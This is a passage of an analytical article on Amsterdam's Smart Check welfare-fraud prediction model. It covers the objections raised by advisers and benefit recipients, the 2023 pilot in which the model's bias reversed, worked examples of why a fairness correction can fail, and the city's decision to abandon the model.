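Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved when the city consulted them. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had been advising the city informally for almost two years, did not approve. He pointed out that equal treatment of migrants overall could conceal unequal treatment of migrant women, and that even a correction for migrant women might fail those in certain neighbourhoods. More fundamentally, he doubted that a city may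 use other people's past behaviour to predict what an applicant will do.

Staff were supposed to make the final check. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would decide whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide on the benefit. The city wrote instructions against automation bias and trained staff to use the model's information.

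This was not a blind check, since the application would usually have reached the first employee because the model had flagged it. It is unclear from the entry whether that employee also saw the numerical score. In the statistics, a false positive is a flag that people later reject, so if staff were inclined to trust the model, they would have recorded some of its errors as correct flags.

### The recipients' objection

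The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The team ran its first bias test on the finished model two months later.

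Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists their reasons. An early version of the model treated a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, which they considered discriminatory. They also objected that the city was using residents' data without enough openness or democratic control. And since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, they found it disproportionate to run everyone's personal data through a model.

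Better fairness scores would have addressed only the first of these objections. Henk Kroon, an advocate for recipients, also feared that officials would hide behind the computer and that errors would become harder to correct. The same concern is central to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which argues that a widespread lack of transparency about risk profiling leaves people powerless to challenge it. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit is less absolute and would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

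De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group". That may be true, but it doesn't refute the 3% figure. The members were asking the city to show that its method of choosing people to investigate was worth the intrusion, and a city that sends investigators to people's homes needs to show this.

### What happened with real applicants

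The pilot ran from April to August 2023 at most and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly more likely than the old process to pick applications that deserved investigation.

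The city's own account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. These performance claims are hard to reconcile with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which is easier to check because Lighthouse published the totals behind its analysis. Neither side could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot.

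Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could be due to chance. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would barely exceed its margin of error. A pilot of this size can easily fail to show whether a model discriminates, especially if someone divides the applicants into smaller groups, as de Zwart wanted.

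### Why the correction might not have lasted

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Chance may explain part of it, but a correction can also fail because new applicants differ from old ones. Imagine that the corrected model flags everyone who has either several addresses or an irregular income, and that nobody has both. The table shows how many people it wrongly flags per 1,000 applicants:

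| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Past data: several addresses | 40 | 70 |
| Past data: irregular income | 60 | 30 |
| **Past data: total** | **100** | **100** |
| New applicants: several addresses | 40 | 70 |
| New applicants: irregular income | 120 | 60 |
| **New applicants: total** | **160** | **130** |

On the past data, the model is perfectly fair by the city's measure. Then irregular incomes become twice as common among honest applicants in both groups. The same model now flags more people overall, and it wrongly flags Dutch applicants 23% more often than applicants in the other group. Its fairness depended on how common each characteristic was in the old data.

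There was good reason to expect the people in the pilot to differ from those in Smart Check's training data. That data came from past investigations, so it covered only people someone had already picked out, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Suppose a model catches 80% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones if half need investigating, but 56 correct flags and 186 wrong ones if only 70 do.

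Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversed bias would have been harder to fix. Reweighting again with the pilot data might have helped, but the team would have had to test that on another group of applicants. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's most informative test was therefore also the first that could harm people.

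### Biased people instead of a biased model

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project because he thought its usefulness did not justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. Council members agreed with his decision in April 2024.

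Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that this decision also meant going back to the caseworkers. The city's test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people should be held to a lower standard than machines. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their findings in 2025.

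Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that recipients had always said so. She saw this as a reason to repair the process, not as an argument for the model. Both sides could therefore have supported an audit of the caseworkers, the one check the city did not follow up.

The standard the city applied also affected the outcome. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the team could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No model or caseworker could meet that condition. In the Swedish breast screening trial, by contrast, data could show whether AI support led to more than 20% more missed cancers than the usual method. Amsterdam could have assigned applications at random to the model or a caseworker and set a limit for the difference in wrong flags. The Participation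 Council would presumably have opposed that experiment too, since its members rejected any scoring of applicants.

### Abandonment as the result of an audit

An audit that can only lead to improvements cannot address the objection that a system should not exist. Amsterdam's audit allowed for abandoning the model, and the city did so within months of its first real use. Other systems did more damage before they were abandoned. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, describes one that calculated the care budgets of people with disabilities in Idaho until a lawsuit forced the state to disclose it and the court found it unconstitutional. By comparison, Amsterdam lost an estimated €535,000, including €35,000 for Deloitte, and subjected some applicants to needless investigations.

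But most of the city's checks had wrongly supported going ahead. The first bias test exposed a serious problem, but after the team reweighted the data, the tests on past applications and the official reviews were favorable. De Zwart and the recipients had given the reasons for stopping before the live pilot produced the evidence. It seems fair to call the pilot a successful audit, because it showed that the model failed, and to count the earlier approvals as failures.

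The journalists added a check that the city hadn't planned. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still scarce. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. The journalists still had to trust the city, which could have sent back false numbers. They saw no sign of that, but the city couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, so the rerun did not fully reproduce the original results.

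The public record is also out of date. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff. That description reflects hopes from before the pilot, and the entry doesn't mention the results.

The Participation Council, which ceased to exist in 2024, had some influence. After its advice, the developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate. But the Participation Council could not stop or delay the pilot, and the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tell officials to make clear from the beginning what they will do with residents' advice, and to explain their choices when they don't follow it. Neither rule would have given the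 recipients a vote. If every pilot had needed the elected council's approval, and the council had been given the recipients' objections and the city's written answer, it would at least have had to debate them before the first applicant was scored.
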